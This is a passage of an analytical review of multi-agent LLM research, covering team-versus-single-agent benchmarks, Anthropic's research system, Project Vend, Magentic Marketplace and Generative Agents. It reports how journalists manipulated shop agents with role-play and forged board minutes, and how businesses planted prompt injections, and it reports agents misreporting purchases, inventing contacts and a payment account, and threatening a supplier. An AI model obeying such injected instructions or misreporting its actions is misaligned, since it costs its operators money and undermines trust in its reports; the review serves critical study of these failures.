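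- A decentralised team is a triangle of three agents, which debate for three rounds and try to agree.
- A hybrid team is the star with a few lines added between its points, so the agents can also contact each other.

The independent team is weaker than its name suggests because it doesn't count votes or pick the best answer. Its results are therefore not evidence against majority voting.

### Gains in finance, losses in planning

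The team columns give the change relative to a single agent, averaged over the models.

| Benchmark | Success of one agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
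| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

Relative changes can make small differences look large. In finance, the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%, which is a big improvement in absolute terms too, but the 9.2% gain in web browsing amounts to about three more tasks out of a hundred. Across all benchmarks and structures, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average.

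The logs contain a possible explanation for the large difference between the finance and planning results. One planning task was to make a wall out of diorite, a type of stone in Minecraft. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. But looking up the recipe takes one step and every agent can already see the inventory, so the first two jobs only produced messages.

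In the merger task, a single agent searched the news, then the filings, then other things one at a time, and didn't search widely enough. The team could divide the question into independent parts, and the orchestrator then had results from each part to combine.

### The 45% threshold

Teams tended to help models that did badly alone. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, repaired 5% of the faulty programs by itself and 35% in a centralised team. Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 70% by itself and 50% in a centralised team. Each figure comes from only 20 tasks, so the true rates could easily be 20 points higher or lower.

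Kim and colleagues put the turning point at a single-agent success rate of about 45%. Above it, they expect extra agents to make results worse. They get this number from an equation fitted to all 260 results. With its other terms left out, the predicted effect of adding agents is proportional to

$$0.040 - 0.236\,P,$$

where $P$ is the single agent's success rate in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero at $P = 0.040/0.236 \approx 0.17$, slightly above average, and Kim and colleagues convert this to about 45%.

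The threshold is less precise than it looks, because the 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the second number were exactly right, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

Kim and colleagues call the threshold their most robust finding, but they seem to base this on the wrong coefficient. The coefficient that passed their strictest test shows only that tasks on which a single agent does well tend to go well in general. The coefficient for the shrinking benefit of extra agents, the 0.236 in the formula, did not pass, with a p-value of 0.105 after adjustment for having only six benchmarks. If there were no such effect, a result at least this strong would turn up about one time in ten.

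Some independent evidence still supports the idea. On the software and command-line tasks, the threshold correctly predicted 15 of 16 cases. Results from three newer models on web browsing also fit it fairly well. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 45% of tasks alone and 48% in its best team, while Gemini 3 Pro went from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. These comparisons slightly overstate the teams' advantage, because the best of four noisy scores will often beat a single noisy score.

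Office tasks are an exception, since a decentralised team improved on a single agent that was already right 62.9% of the time. The 45% figure is probably best read as a rough indication that adding agents helps little when one agent usually succeeds alone.

### Were the budgets equal?

Kim and colleagues describe the structures as matched for computation, but their own figures show large differences.

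| | Average turns per task | Success per token, relative to one agent | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 7.2 | 100% | 1.0 |
| Independent | 11.4 | 63% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 35% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 32% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 20% | 5.1 |

The hybrid team's average success rate was almost the same as the single agent's (45.2% and 46.6%), but its success per token was only a fifth as high. This implies that the team used nearly five times as many tokens per task. The researchers may have matched one kind of token, such as those spent on reasoning, and let the total vary.

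How much a difference in resources matters depends on the result, and *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) sets out a useful rule for such comparisons. If a single agent does at least as well as a team with no more resources, the team has no advantage. But a team's lead can be credited to teamwork only if the single agent had at least as many resources.

By this rule, the losses in planning are convincing, because the teams did worse despite taking more turns. The gain in finance is less clear, because a single agent allowed 28 steps instead of ten might have closed part of the gap. Kim and colleagues did not test this.

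Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also re-examined nine published studies, including Kim and colleagues'. In 123 comparisons, a team beat one attempt by a single agent and the study also reported a stronger baseline, such as a vote over several attempts. The team's lead disappeared against that baseline in 53 of these comparisons. Across 474 comparisons with a stronger or resource-matched baseline, the team was not ahead in 74%, and it trailed by 4.2 points on average. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, however, so we can't infer from these results how often teams fail in general.

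### Where the effort goes

Kim and colleagues' explanation starts with the budget, which averages 4,800 reasoning tokens per task. If three agents share that equally, each has 1,600 and must use some of them for messages. This does little harm when each agent has a small, separate job. In planning, every agent has to keep track of the whole situation, so all three use tokens on much of the same reasoning.

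The cost also grows faster than the team. Kim and colleagues fit the number of turns with

$$T = 2.72\,(n + 0.5)^{1.724},$$

where $n$ is the number of agents. This gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. They conclude that a fixed budget gets too thin beyond three or four agents. But the formula comes from the averages of the five structures, none of which had more than a few agents. In a separate test with up to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

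Messages also lose information, since the orchestrator sees only another agent's report on a filing. If the report leaves out a footnote that turns out to matter, the orchestrator has no cue to request it.

The third part of the explanation is how errors spread. In an independent team, a wrong revenue figure from one agent goes straight into the joint answer. An orchestrator might detect that the figure conflicts with another agent's report.

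### What "17.2 times" means

The best-known numbers from the study are that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times. It is easy to read this as 17 times as many wrong answers, but that would be impossible. Single agents failed at 53.4% of tasks on average and independent teams at 63.0%, so the ratio of failures is

$$\frac{0.630}{0.534} \approx 1.2.$$

A team that failed at everything would reach only 1.9.

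The 17.2 is a different measure, which Kim and colleagues call trace-level amplification. They estimate it from the tokens in the agents' logs, and it is meant to capture how much extra work coordination failures cause. Its value for independent teams is hard to interpret because these agents don't coordinate, and their coordination failure rate in the same study is zero. The measure also had no clear effect on success once the equation included the other factors.

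Single agents failed to use something they had already established in about 16–25% of cases, depending on the setting, compared with 24.1% for independent teams and 8.3% for centralised ones. Having an orchestrator read everything therefore seems to help. Hybrid teams had the most trouble with misread messages and conflicting assignments because they had more channels in which to misunderstand each other. Their rate was 12.4%, compared with 1.8% for centralised teams.

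### How far to trust the equation

The equation is meant to let a developer predict how well a structure will work before building it. Kim and colleagues measure its accuracy with

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $y$ is the actual success rate, $\hat{y}$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average. A value of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average. In cross-validation, the researchers fit the equation to four fifths of the results and predict the remaining fifth, then repeat this until they have predicted every result once.

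The cross-validated $R^2$ was 0.373, so the typical error is about $\sqrt{1 - 0.373} \approx 79\%$ of the error from always predicting the average. That is an improvement, but far too small for a developer to predict whether a team will succeed 50% or 65% of the time. A simpler equation with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents had an $R^2$ of 0.360, so the measurements of overhead, messages and errors added almost nothing to the accuracy of the predictions.

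The same equation picked the best structure for 87% of the combinations not used to fit it, compared with 20% for guessing. It can do this even when its predicted scores are inaccurate, because the choice depends only on their order. For example, the scores could all be 15 points too high and still rank the structures correctly.

The test was also fairly easy, because the equation had already been fitted to results from other models on the same benchmarks. If most models plan best as a single agent, the equation can reflect that pattern and predict the same for the next model. The equation doesn't include benchmark names, but each of the six benchmarks has a different number of tools, so the number of tools can identify the benchmark.

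The equation was much less accurate on the three newer models. It predicted that the hybrid structure would be best for all of them, with a success rate of 56%. The hybrid teams reached 39–44%, and each model did better in a centralised team, a decentralised team or both, with a best result of 48–50%. A developer with a new model or a new kind of task should probably run a small test before relying on the equation.

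### Why a message can't add information

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a more general argument for a single agent. Suppose one agent has read that restaurant A is closed on Friday and restaurant B is open, but tells a second agent only that both have good vegetarian food. The second agent must guess where to book for Friday, so it will be wrong half the time. An agent that had read the original pages would always choose correctly.

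In general, let $Y$ be the right answer, $C$ everything the single agent can read, and $M$ the messages a team produces from $C$. Information theory measures how much one thing reveals about another by their mutual information, $I$. A result called the data processing inequality then gives

$$I(Y; C) \ge I(Y; M).$$

In the example, $C$ carries one bit of information about the right choice, and $M$ carries none. A better message could have carried the whole bit, but no message could have carried more than the pages did.

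The lowest possible error rate follows the same order. A single agent with the full context could write itself the same messages a team would send, ignore everything else and make the same decision, so its best strategy is at least as good as the team's.

The argument is correct, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that the single agent makes perfect use of its context, which no current model does. The proof also doesn't cover how much computation this would take, so the equal token budget has to come from the experiment. The second assumption is that the single agent has access to everything the team knows. This holds when all the agents start from the same text, but it may not when five agents search different parts of the web and find more than fits in one agent's context window.

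### Equal budgets for thinking

Tran and Kiela tested four models from three families, without tools, on questions that require linking several facts in sequence. They gave a single agent and a team the same total budget of thinking tokens, which a model spends on reasoning before it answers, so the agents in a team had to share it. In a sequential team, a planner split the question into steps for different agents. In a team with roles, two agents answered the question, a third collected facts and a fourth looked for pitfalls. In a debate, two agents answered and criticised each other.

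The table gives the average accuracy over all models and both sets of questions.

| Thinking tokens | One agent | Sequential | Roles | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 36.3% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 36.5% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 39.8% | 40.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% | 42.0% |

The single agent was ahead at every budget except the smallest, where Tran and Kiela say that neither approach produced useful reasoning. But its average lead over debate was never more than three points, and it almost vanished at 10,000 tokens. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate was often slightly ahead on the harder questions. A single agent usually did at least as well and used fewer tokens, but it was not always better, so the paper's title slightly overstates the results.

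The budgets were upper limits, and the models often stopped well below them. On the harder questions, with a limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced roughly 220–290 tokens of visible thinking as a single agent and 480–570 as a sequential team. The team explored about twice as many people, places and other entities but got fewer questions right. The breadth sometimes helped, and the team got 72 questions right that the single agent missed. But the single agent got 124 right that the team missed, and in 23 of those the team had mentioned the correct answer in its reasoning and then dropped it.

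### When teams catch up

Tran and Kiela expected teams to catch up when a single agent can't use its context properly or when the team spends more computation. They tested the first condition by damaging the text that Qwen3-30B received. The single agent was still ahead of the sequential team when random tokens replaced 30% of the text, but the team was clearly better at 70%. The team also did better when a mask symbol hid 70% of the tokens.

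The single agent kept a small lead under two other kinds of damage, when 70% of the tokens were missing and when the researchers added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic. A long or cluttered text may therefore not be enough reason to use a team. Few real documents are 70% nonsense, so it is also unclear how often a team would have an advantage in practice.

A more natural reason to use a team is that the agents know different things. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with five Llama-3.1-8B agents that had to choose one of four candidates. All five saw four facts that favoured the wrong candidate. Each also saw two of six other facts that favoured the right candidate, so they had to pool what they knew.

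After a debate, the team of five agents was right 18.2% of the time, less than the 25% expected from guessing. One agent that could read all the facts was right 92.5% of the time and used about 800 tokens, compared with the team's 23,600. In only 6% of cases did all five agents mention all of their private facts. The debate did beat a vote among agents that each saw only part of the evidence, because most of those agents chose the wrong candidate. The model tested was small, and stronger ones may be better at sharing facts.

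The result suggests that dividing information among agents is a bad idea when one agent could read it all, though a team has a better case when no single agent could. According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, a team could also outperform a single agent if something outside the conversation, such as a program's tests, checks its work, or if it combines models that make different mistakes.

### Anthropic's research system

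The best-known case for using several agents comes from Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). To answer questions that need a lot of searching, a lead agent makes a plan and saves it outside its context window, in case the conversation grows past 200,000 tokens and is cut off. It then starts subagents, usually three to five, which search at the same time and send back what they found. The lead agent decides whether more searching is needed. At the end, another agent matches the claims in the report to their sources.

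On Anthropic's internal test, a team led by Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the companies among its agents and found the answer, while the single agent searched them one after another and failed.

A team should do well on this sort of task, because each company's board can be looked up separately. But the budgets were not equal. Anthropic reports that its agents use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as one agent. In a separate analysis of a web-browsing benchmark, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in results. Anthropic says teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the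 problem.

That fits Tran and Kiela's second condition, so we can't tell how much of the 90.2% came from the division of labour. Anthropic also doesn't give the absolute scores or the number of questions behind that figure, and nobody outside the company can repeat the test.

Still, "just give one agent four times as many tokens" may not be a practical alternative. Suppose a single agent makes 100 searches that each add 2,000 tokens to its history. By the last search, the history almost fills a window of 200,000 tokens. The agent has also reread its earlier results at every step, which adds up to

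$$2{,}000 \times \frac{100 \times 99}{2} = 9.9 \text{ million tokens.}$$

Five subagents with 20 searches each would reread only 1.9 million tokens in total, and none would have more than 40,000 tokens of results in its history. A team can therefore cost less than a single agent for the same long search, at least before any savings from caching, but each subagent sees only a fifth of the results.

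Early versions of the lead agent also used teams when they weren't needed, starting as many as 50 subagents for simple questions. When the lead agent gave only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent researched the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic's developers responded with more detailed instructions and rules on effort, such as using one agent and 3–10 tool calls to find a simple fact. They considered most programming less suited to teams than research because it has fewer parts that agents can work on separately.

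### Parallel agents in 2026

In newer results, teams still do better at some kinds of search. In *SwarmResearch* (2026), an orchestrator directs several coding agents that look for better solutions to open-ended problems in mathematics, computer systems and programming contests. The team beat EvoX, a program based on evolutionary search, on 13 of 15 problems. With the same $50 per problem, it also did better than another team of agents on at least eight.

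Problems like these suit parallel work because a program can score every solution and only the best one counts. If ten agents try ten different ideas, only one idea has to work. But neither comparison shows what a single agent could have found with the same $50.

Speed is a separate reason to use several agents, even if they are no more accurate than one. Anthropic reports that running subagents and tool calls in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. *SwarmBench* (2026) measures this kind of speedup by dividing the time the work would take in sequence by the time it actually took. If three subagents need four, five and nine minutes, the speedup is $18/9 = 2$, because the orchestrator has to wait for the slowest one.

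This number can overstate the benefit. If the first two subagents ran the same searches, the gain would still be 2, even though one of them added nothing useful. The benchmark's results suggest that running many subagents at once is not enough, and the orchestrator also has to avoid repeated work and unnecessary waiting.

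## Project Vend: a shop run by one agent, then by several

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests what AI agents can do, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent worked alone for about a month and lost money. The two companies later gave the shop newer models, better tools and two more agents, and weeks with a loss became rare.

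Project Vend is one of the few cases in which the same business ran first with one agent and then with several. Its customers were real people who tried hard to get things for free. But almost everything else about the shop changed too, so it is hard to tell how much the extra agents helped.

### A fridge, some baskets and an iPad

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad where customers paid. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it under the nickname Claudius. Its prompt instructed it to make a profit by stocking popular products and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It had five tools:

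- web search, to find products and suppliers
- email, to order stock and to ask people at Andon Labs to fill the shelves for an hourly fee
- notes on matters such as the shop's balance, because the full history would not fit in the context window
- the office chat program Slack, to talk to customers
- control of the prices at the checkout

The email tool was partly a pretence. It could not reach the outside world, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

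### Cheap cubes and a discount for everyone

Claudius did some of the work well. It quickly found two suppliers of Dutch chocolate milk, started taking pre-orders when an employee suggested it, and refused requests for dangerous substances.

Claudius was much worse at making money. One customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, when six cans cost $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a fridge where employees could take the same drink for free, and kept the price after a customer pointed this out. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

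The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. An employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted one too, and Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost.

Employees also talked Claudius into discounts, including 25% off for anyone who worked at Anthropic. Suppose a snack costs the shop $2.40 and sells for $3. With 25% off, the price is $2.25 and the shop loses 15 cents on every sale. When an employee objected that 99% of the customers worked at Anthropic, Claudius called this an excellent point and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

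Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. Memory may also have contributed, since the agent can follow its decision to stop discounts only if that decision is in its context when the next customer asks.

### The blue blazer

On March 31, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, but nobody by that name worked there. When an employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*.

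The next morning, Claudius offered to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security team.

The episode ended after Claudius noted that it was April Fool's Day. It recorded a fictitious meeting in which the security team explained that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was a person. Claudius repeated this explanation to employees and returned to normal.

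Anthropic doesn't know what caused this. An invented detail may have entered the history, and Claudius may have kept its later replies consistent with it, much as AutoGPT treated its own false statements as facts. The invented meeting may then have given Claudius a reason to drop the story. The setup had also misled Claudius in places, since some of what it took for email was really Slack.

### A manager and a merchandise maker

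Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) covers the second phase. Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced the old model. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records on customers, check prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. A person still had to check every purchase. The business grew to several machines in San Francisco, New York and London.

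Anthropic also added two agents. Seymour Cash, the "CEO", set targets such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report to it in a Slack channel. The other agent, Clothius, designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other merchandise.

After Seymour's arrival, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. Seymour refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently, but approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89% of the total. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop more per sale than a discount does. The shop still gets $2.25 for a $3 snack sold at 25% off, but nothing if it refunds the snack.

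Anthropic concludes that the shop may have started to make money despite its manager, Seymour. Seymour and Claudius ran on the same model, so they shared many of its blind spots, a problem that also limits debate between copies of one model.

Seymour's arithmetic wasn't reliable either. In one message, it reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25. The correct figure was $12,350.80.

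A proposal about onions shows the shared blind spots more clearly. An engineer asked the shop to agree in advance on a price for a large amount of onions in January. Seymour suggested 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere in January, and the two sides would settle the difference in price. If onions rose to $0.80, for example, the shop would owe the engineer $60. The shop would not handle any onions itself, so the deal was a bet on their price, and US law has banned such onion contracts since 1958. Neither agent objected, and Seymour cancelled the plan only after another employee mentioned the law.

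The agents' conversations also drifted away from business. Anthropic's staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the two had been chatting all night. In one exchange, Seymour declared "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE" and Claudius called this the absolute pinnacle of achievement. Seymour still mentioned business after almost 13 hours, reporting $527 and an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents". The agents seem to have answered each other's praise with more praise, much as CAMEL's agents kept thanking each other. Firmer prompts eventually stopped these exchanges.

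### What made the shop profitable?

Anthropic made many of these changes within a few months and kept adjusting the system, without a comparison in which only one thing changed.

| Change | What happened | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models | Better sourcing and pricing | New tools and prompts |
| A rule to research price and delivery time before quoting | Higher prices and longer but more realistic waits | Newer models, better search |
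| The manager | Fewer discounts and free items, more refunds and credits | Better prompts, and employees who had tired of asking for discounts |
| The merchandise agent | Many profitable products | A laser engraver that made it easier to profit from tungsten cubes |

Anthropic says the research rule was among the changes that helped most. A single agent can follow such a rule, so this part of the improvement is not evidence for using several agents.

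Clothius is better evidence. It had its own products and tools, so Claudius could concentrate on food and drink. This fits the finding that teams do best when their members' jobs are largely independent. Anthropic says only that the clear separation of roles was part of the reason for Clothius's success. Switching Seymour off every other week would have been a simple way to measure how much the manager helped.

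### Journalists stage a coup

In November 2025, Anthropic let Wall Street Journal journalists try both versions. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (Stern, 2025), republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, describes the next three weeks.

In the first version, a single agent called Claudius ran the shop using Sonnet 3.7. It kept to its rules while only a few people could write to it, but then nearly 70 journalists joined the channel. One of them spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and Claudius announced a day of free goods. Another cited a made-up company rule and told it to stop charging, and all prices dropped to zero. Claudius also bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, which it gave away. It was soon more than $1,000 in debt, though the newspaper later returned the PlayStation.

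After a week, Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4.5 and added Seymour. Claudius and Seymour refused price cuts for a while. Then the journalist behind the Soviet story sent Claudius a forged document stating that the business existed to bring fun and joy to the newspaper's staff. She also sent minutes saying that a board meeting had suspended Seymour's powers and all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, who accepted it after they discussed it, and everything became free again.

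The journalist also had to convince a second agent, Seymour, but Seymour doesn't seem to have had an independent source of information. It heard about the board from Claudius, and there is no sign that either agent checked the documents with anyone outside the chat. If the checkout software had been set to block prices below cost, it would have blocked them however official the documents looked.

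Anthropic and Andon Labs suspect that Claudius lost track of its instructions as its context window filled up. Anthropic also told Stern that this model had fewer safeguards than the public version of Claude, so the test may make the public models look worse than they are. But the journalists only had to persuade Claudius that its owners wanted it to be generous, which didn't require breaking any safeguard against dangerous requests.

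### Shops and cafés in 2026

Andon Labs has since moved on to larger businesses. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes shops and cafés where a lead agent directs others that handle purchasing, customers and deliveries. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, says he doesn't think people could run the original vending machine much better. He has an interest in that claim, and he offers no comparison with a machine run by people.

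Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 journalists at *Fortune* tested a newer agent called Vendo, whose job was to buy supplies for the event. It rejected a forged letter on hotel stationery, but this may not show progress since the fake board meeting, because Petersson's comments suggest that the letter was meant to obtain illegal goods, and Claudius had already refused dangerous requests in 2025. Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded some items as bought that it hadn't bought. It ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time. Petersson acknowledged that the agent gets overwhelmed by a hundred requests at once.

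Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, has been a harder test. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 to run the business. Luna hired two people but failed to schedule anyone for the opening day, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). It got one of them to come in at the last minute. Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026) reports that Luna kept ordering too many candles and told callers it had ordered tea from a particular supplier, though the shop doesn't sell tea.

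The shop had lost about $13,000 by April, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. Luna estimated that the shop needed to earn around $500 a day to break even. Rent alone is about $247 a day, and two full-time workers at an assumed $20 an hour would add $228, so the estimate is plausible only if it means $500 after paying for the goods. A reporter who visited in September found no customers, as Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays.

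A café in Stockholm run by another agent may have better prospects. However, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) appeared only weeks after the café opened, and some early customers probably came because an AI was in charge.

### Agents on both sides of a sale

Claudius sold to people, but agents can also trade with each other. In December 2025, Anthropic's *Project Deal* gave employees their own Claude agents, which bought and sold the employees' belongings for a week. Each agent had $100 to spend, and the agents made 186 deals in total, for items ranging from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls. The result suggests agents can handle simple trades when nobody is trying to trick them.

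*Anthropic’s AI‑Powered Marketplace*, a second-hand summary by AI Insight Log, reports that sellers whose agents used the stronger Opus model got about $4 more per item than those whose agents used the smaller Haiku model, and that participants often didn't notice. If this holds up, people with weaker agents may lose money without realizing it.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a controlled study by a Microsoft team, simulates a market in which every customer and business has an agent. The customers want food from a Mexican restaurant or work from a contractor. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's agent can search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive offers and pay. It doesn't know at first which business has what the customer wants, and the businesses don't know the customer's budget.

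The team scored each purchase by

$$U = V \times F - P,$$

where $V$ is the value of a suitable order to the customer, set at twice the average price, and $P$ is the price paid. $F$ is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Suppose a customer wants a dish that costs $11 on average, at a restaurant with live music. Buying it for $10 at the right place scores $22 - 10 = 12$. Buying it for $10 at a place without music scores $-10$, so a nearly suitable restaurant is worth no more than a completely unsuitable one.

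When the search returned only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. With a more realistic search, all the models did worse.

More search results made the choices even worse. When the number of results rose from three to 100, the total score fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it may do better at its normal settings. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. Gemini contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its choices.

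### The first offer usually wins

One likely reason is that agents tended to accept the first offer they received. Across the models, they chose the first of three offers in 60–100% of cases. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it every time in some settings. GPT-4.1 showed the weakest tendency, choosing the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time.

Bansal and colleagues report that answering first gives a 10- to 30-fold advantage, far above GPT-4.1's ratio of 4.5. Such ratios are unstable when the third offer almost never wins. GPT-4.1's percentages also match 9 and 2 choices out of 15, so the samples may have been small.

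It isn't clear how much this habit costs customers. In a related test of search order, the three businesses were identical. If they were also identical here, taking the first offer was a sensible way to save time. But the habit does harm when offers differ. If the first restaurant charges $12 and a slower one charges $9 for the same meal, the customer loses $3, and restaurants have more reason to answer quickly than to lower their prices.

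Developers could probably reduce the problem by having the program collect offers for a fixed time and show them to the agent all at once. The study didn't test this.

### Fake awards and hidden instructions

Bansal and colleagues also let businesses cheat in their descriptions. Some claimed awards they hadn't won, invented satisfied customers or warned of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. Others used prompt injection. The milder version told customer agents to always choose that business, and the stronger one was disguised as an emergency message about an E. coli outbreak and fraud investigations at competitors.

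Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by these tactics, and GPT-4.1 was nearly as resistant. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them but was vulnerable to the stronger injection in the restaurant market. With GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, injections often sent every payment to the cheating business. Fake awards and reviews also worked on the small models.

Resisting manipulation and shopping around are evidently different skills, since Sonnet 4.5 was the model most resistant to manipulation here but also one of the quickest to accept a first offer. It was less resistant at the Wall Street Journal, where it accepted the forged board minutes.

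The difference may be that the journalists could adapt more than the simulated businesses could. Each business wrote one description and kept it, while the journalists could see an attempt fail and try something else, for days, in an ever-longer conversation. Letting the businesses rewrite their descriptions after every lost sale would be a harder test and closer to what agents would face in a real market.

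## Agent societies: from a simulated town to Moltbook

The agents in Project Vend ran a shop together, but other projects have put agents together without a shared job, to see what they do. In 2023, researchers placed 25 agents in a simulated town closed to outsiders. In January 2026, an entrepreneur opened Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and anyone could send an agent there.

### A town with 25 inhabitants

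In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) built Smallville, a small town that resembles the computer game The Sims. Each inhabitant is an agent that starts with a paragraph about its life. John Lin, for example, keeps a pharmacy, lives with his wife Mei and son Eddy, and likes to discuss local politics with his colleague Tom. All the agents ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo. At each step, an agent writes a sentence about what it is doing, and the program moves its figure on the map. Agents that meet can start a conversation.

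The program records everything an agent notices as short sentences in a list called the memory stream. Many entries are as dull as "the refrigerator is empty", and there are soon far too many for the context window. The program therefore scores every entry and puts only the best ones in the prompt:

$$\text{score} = \text{recency} + \text{importance} + \text{relevance}$$

Recency is $0.995^t$, where $t$ is the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the entry. Importance is a score from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns to the event when it happens, such as 2 for cleaning a room and 8 for asking a crush out on a date. Relevance is the similarity between the entry's embedding and the embedding of the current situation. The program then rescales each of the three so that the lowest value is 0 and the highest is 1.

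Suppose Isabella, who works at the café, has only three memories and sees her friend Maria come in. Raw values are before the arrows, and rescaled values are after them.

| Isabella's memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refrigerator is empty (1 hour ago) | 0.995 → 1 | 2 → 0 | 0.2 → 0 | 1.00 |
| Maria was studying for a chemistry test (24 hours ago) | 0.887 → 0.48 | 4 → 0.33 | 0.6 → 0.8 | 1.61 |
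| Maria and Isabella talked about a party (48 hours ago) | 0.786 → 0 | 8 → 1 | 0.7 → 1 | 2.00 |

The party ranks first, although it is the oldest memory. Without the rescaling, importance would almost entirely determine the ranking, because the importance scores here differ by six points and the recency scores by only about 0.2.

When the importance marks of recent events add up to more than 150, which happens two or three times a day, the agent also reflects. The model reads the 100 latest entries and names three questions it could answer from them. The program retrieves entries for each question, and the model draws conclusions and lists the entries that support them. These conclusions go into the memory stream too, so later reflections can build on them. The researchers asked Klaus, a student, whom he would like to spend an hour with. Without reflections, he chose Wolfgang because he ran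 into this neighbour most often. With reflections, he chose Maria, who shares his interest in research.

Planning keeps agents from repeating what they have already done. If the model generated Klaus's actions one moment at a time without a plan, he would have lunch at 12:00, at 12:30 and again at 1:00. Each agent drafts its day in five to eight parts, then divides these into hour-long blocks and finally into steps of 5–15 minutes. It can change the plan when something unexpected happens.

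### Five guests at a party

At the start, only Isabella knew about a Valentine's Day party at the café, because the researchers had written the idea into her memory. She invited customers, and Maria helped her decorate. After two game days, 12 other agents had heard about the party, and five of them came. Of the seven who didn't, three said they had other commitments, and four said they were interested but had made no plan to go.

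News that Sam was running for mayor spread from him to seven others. Park and colleagues checked the memory of every agent that claimed to know about either event and found the conversation where it had heard the news. Of the 300 possible pairs of agents, the share who knew each other rose from 0.167 (about 50 pairs) to 0.74 (about 222).

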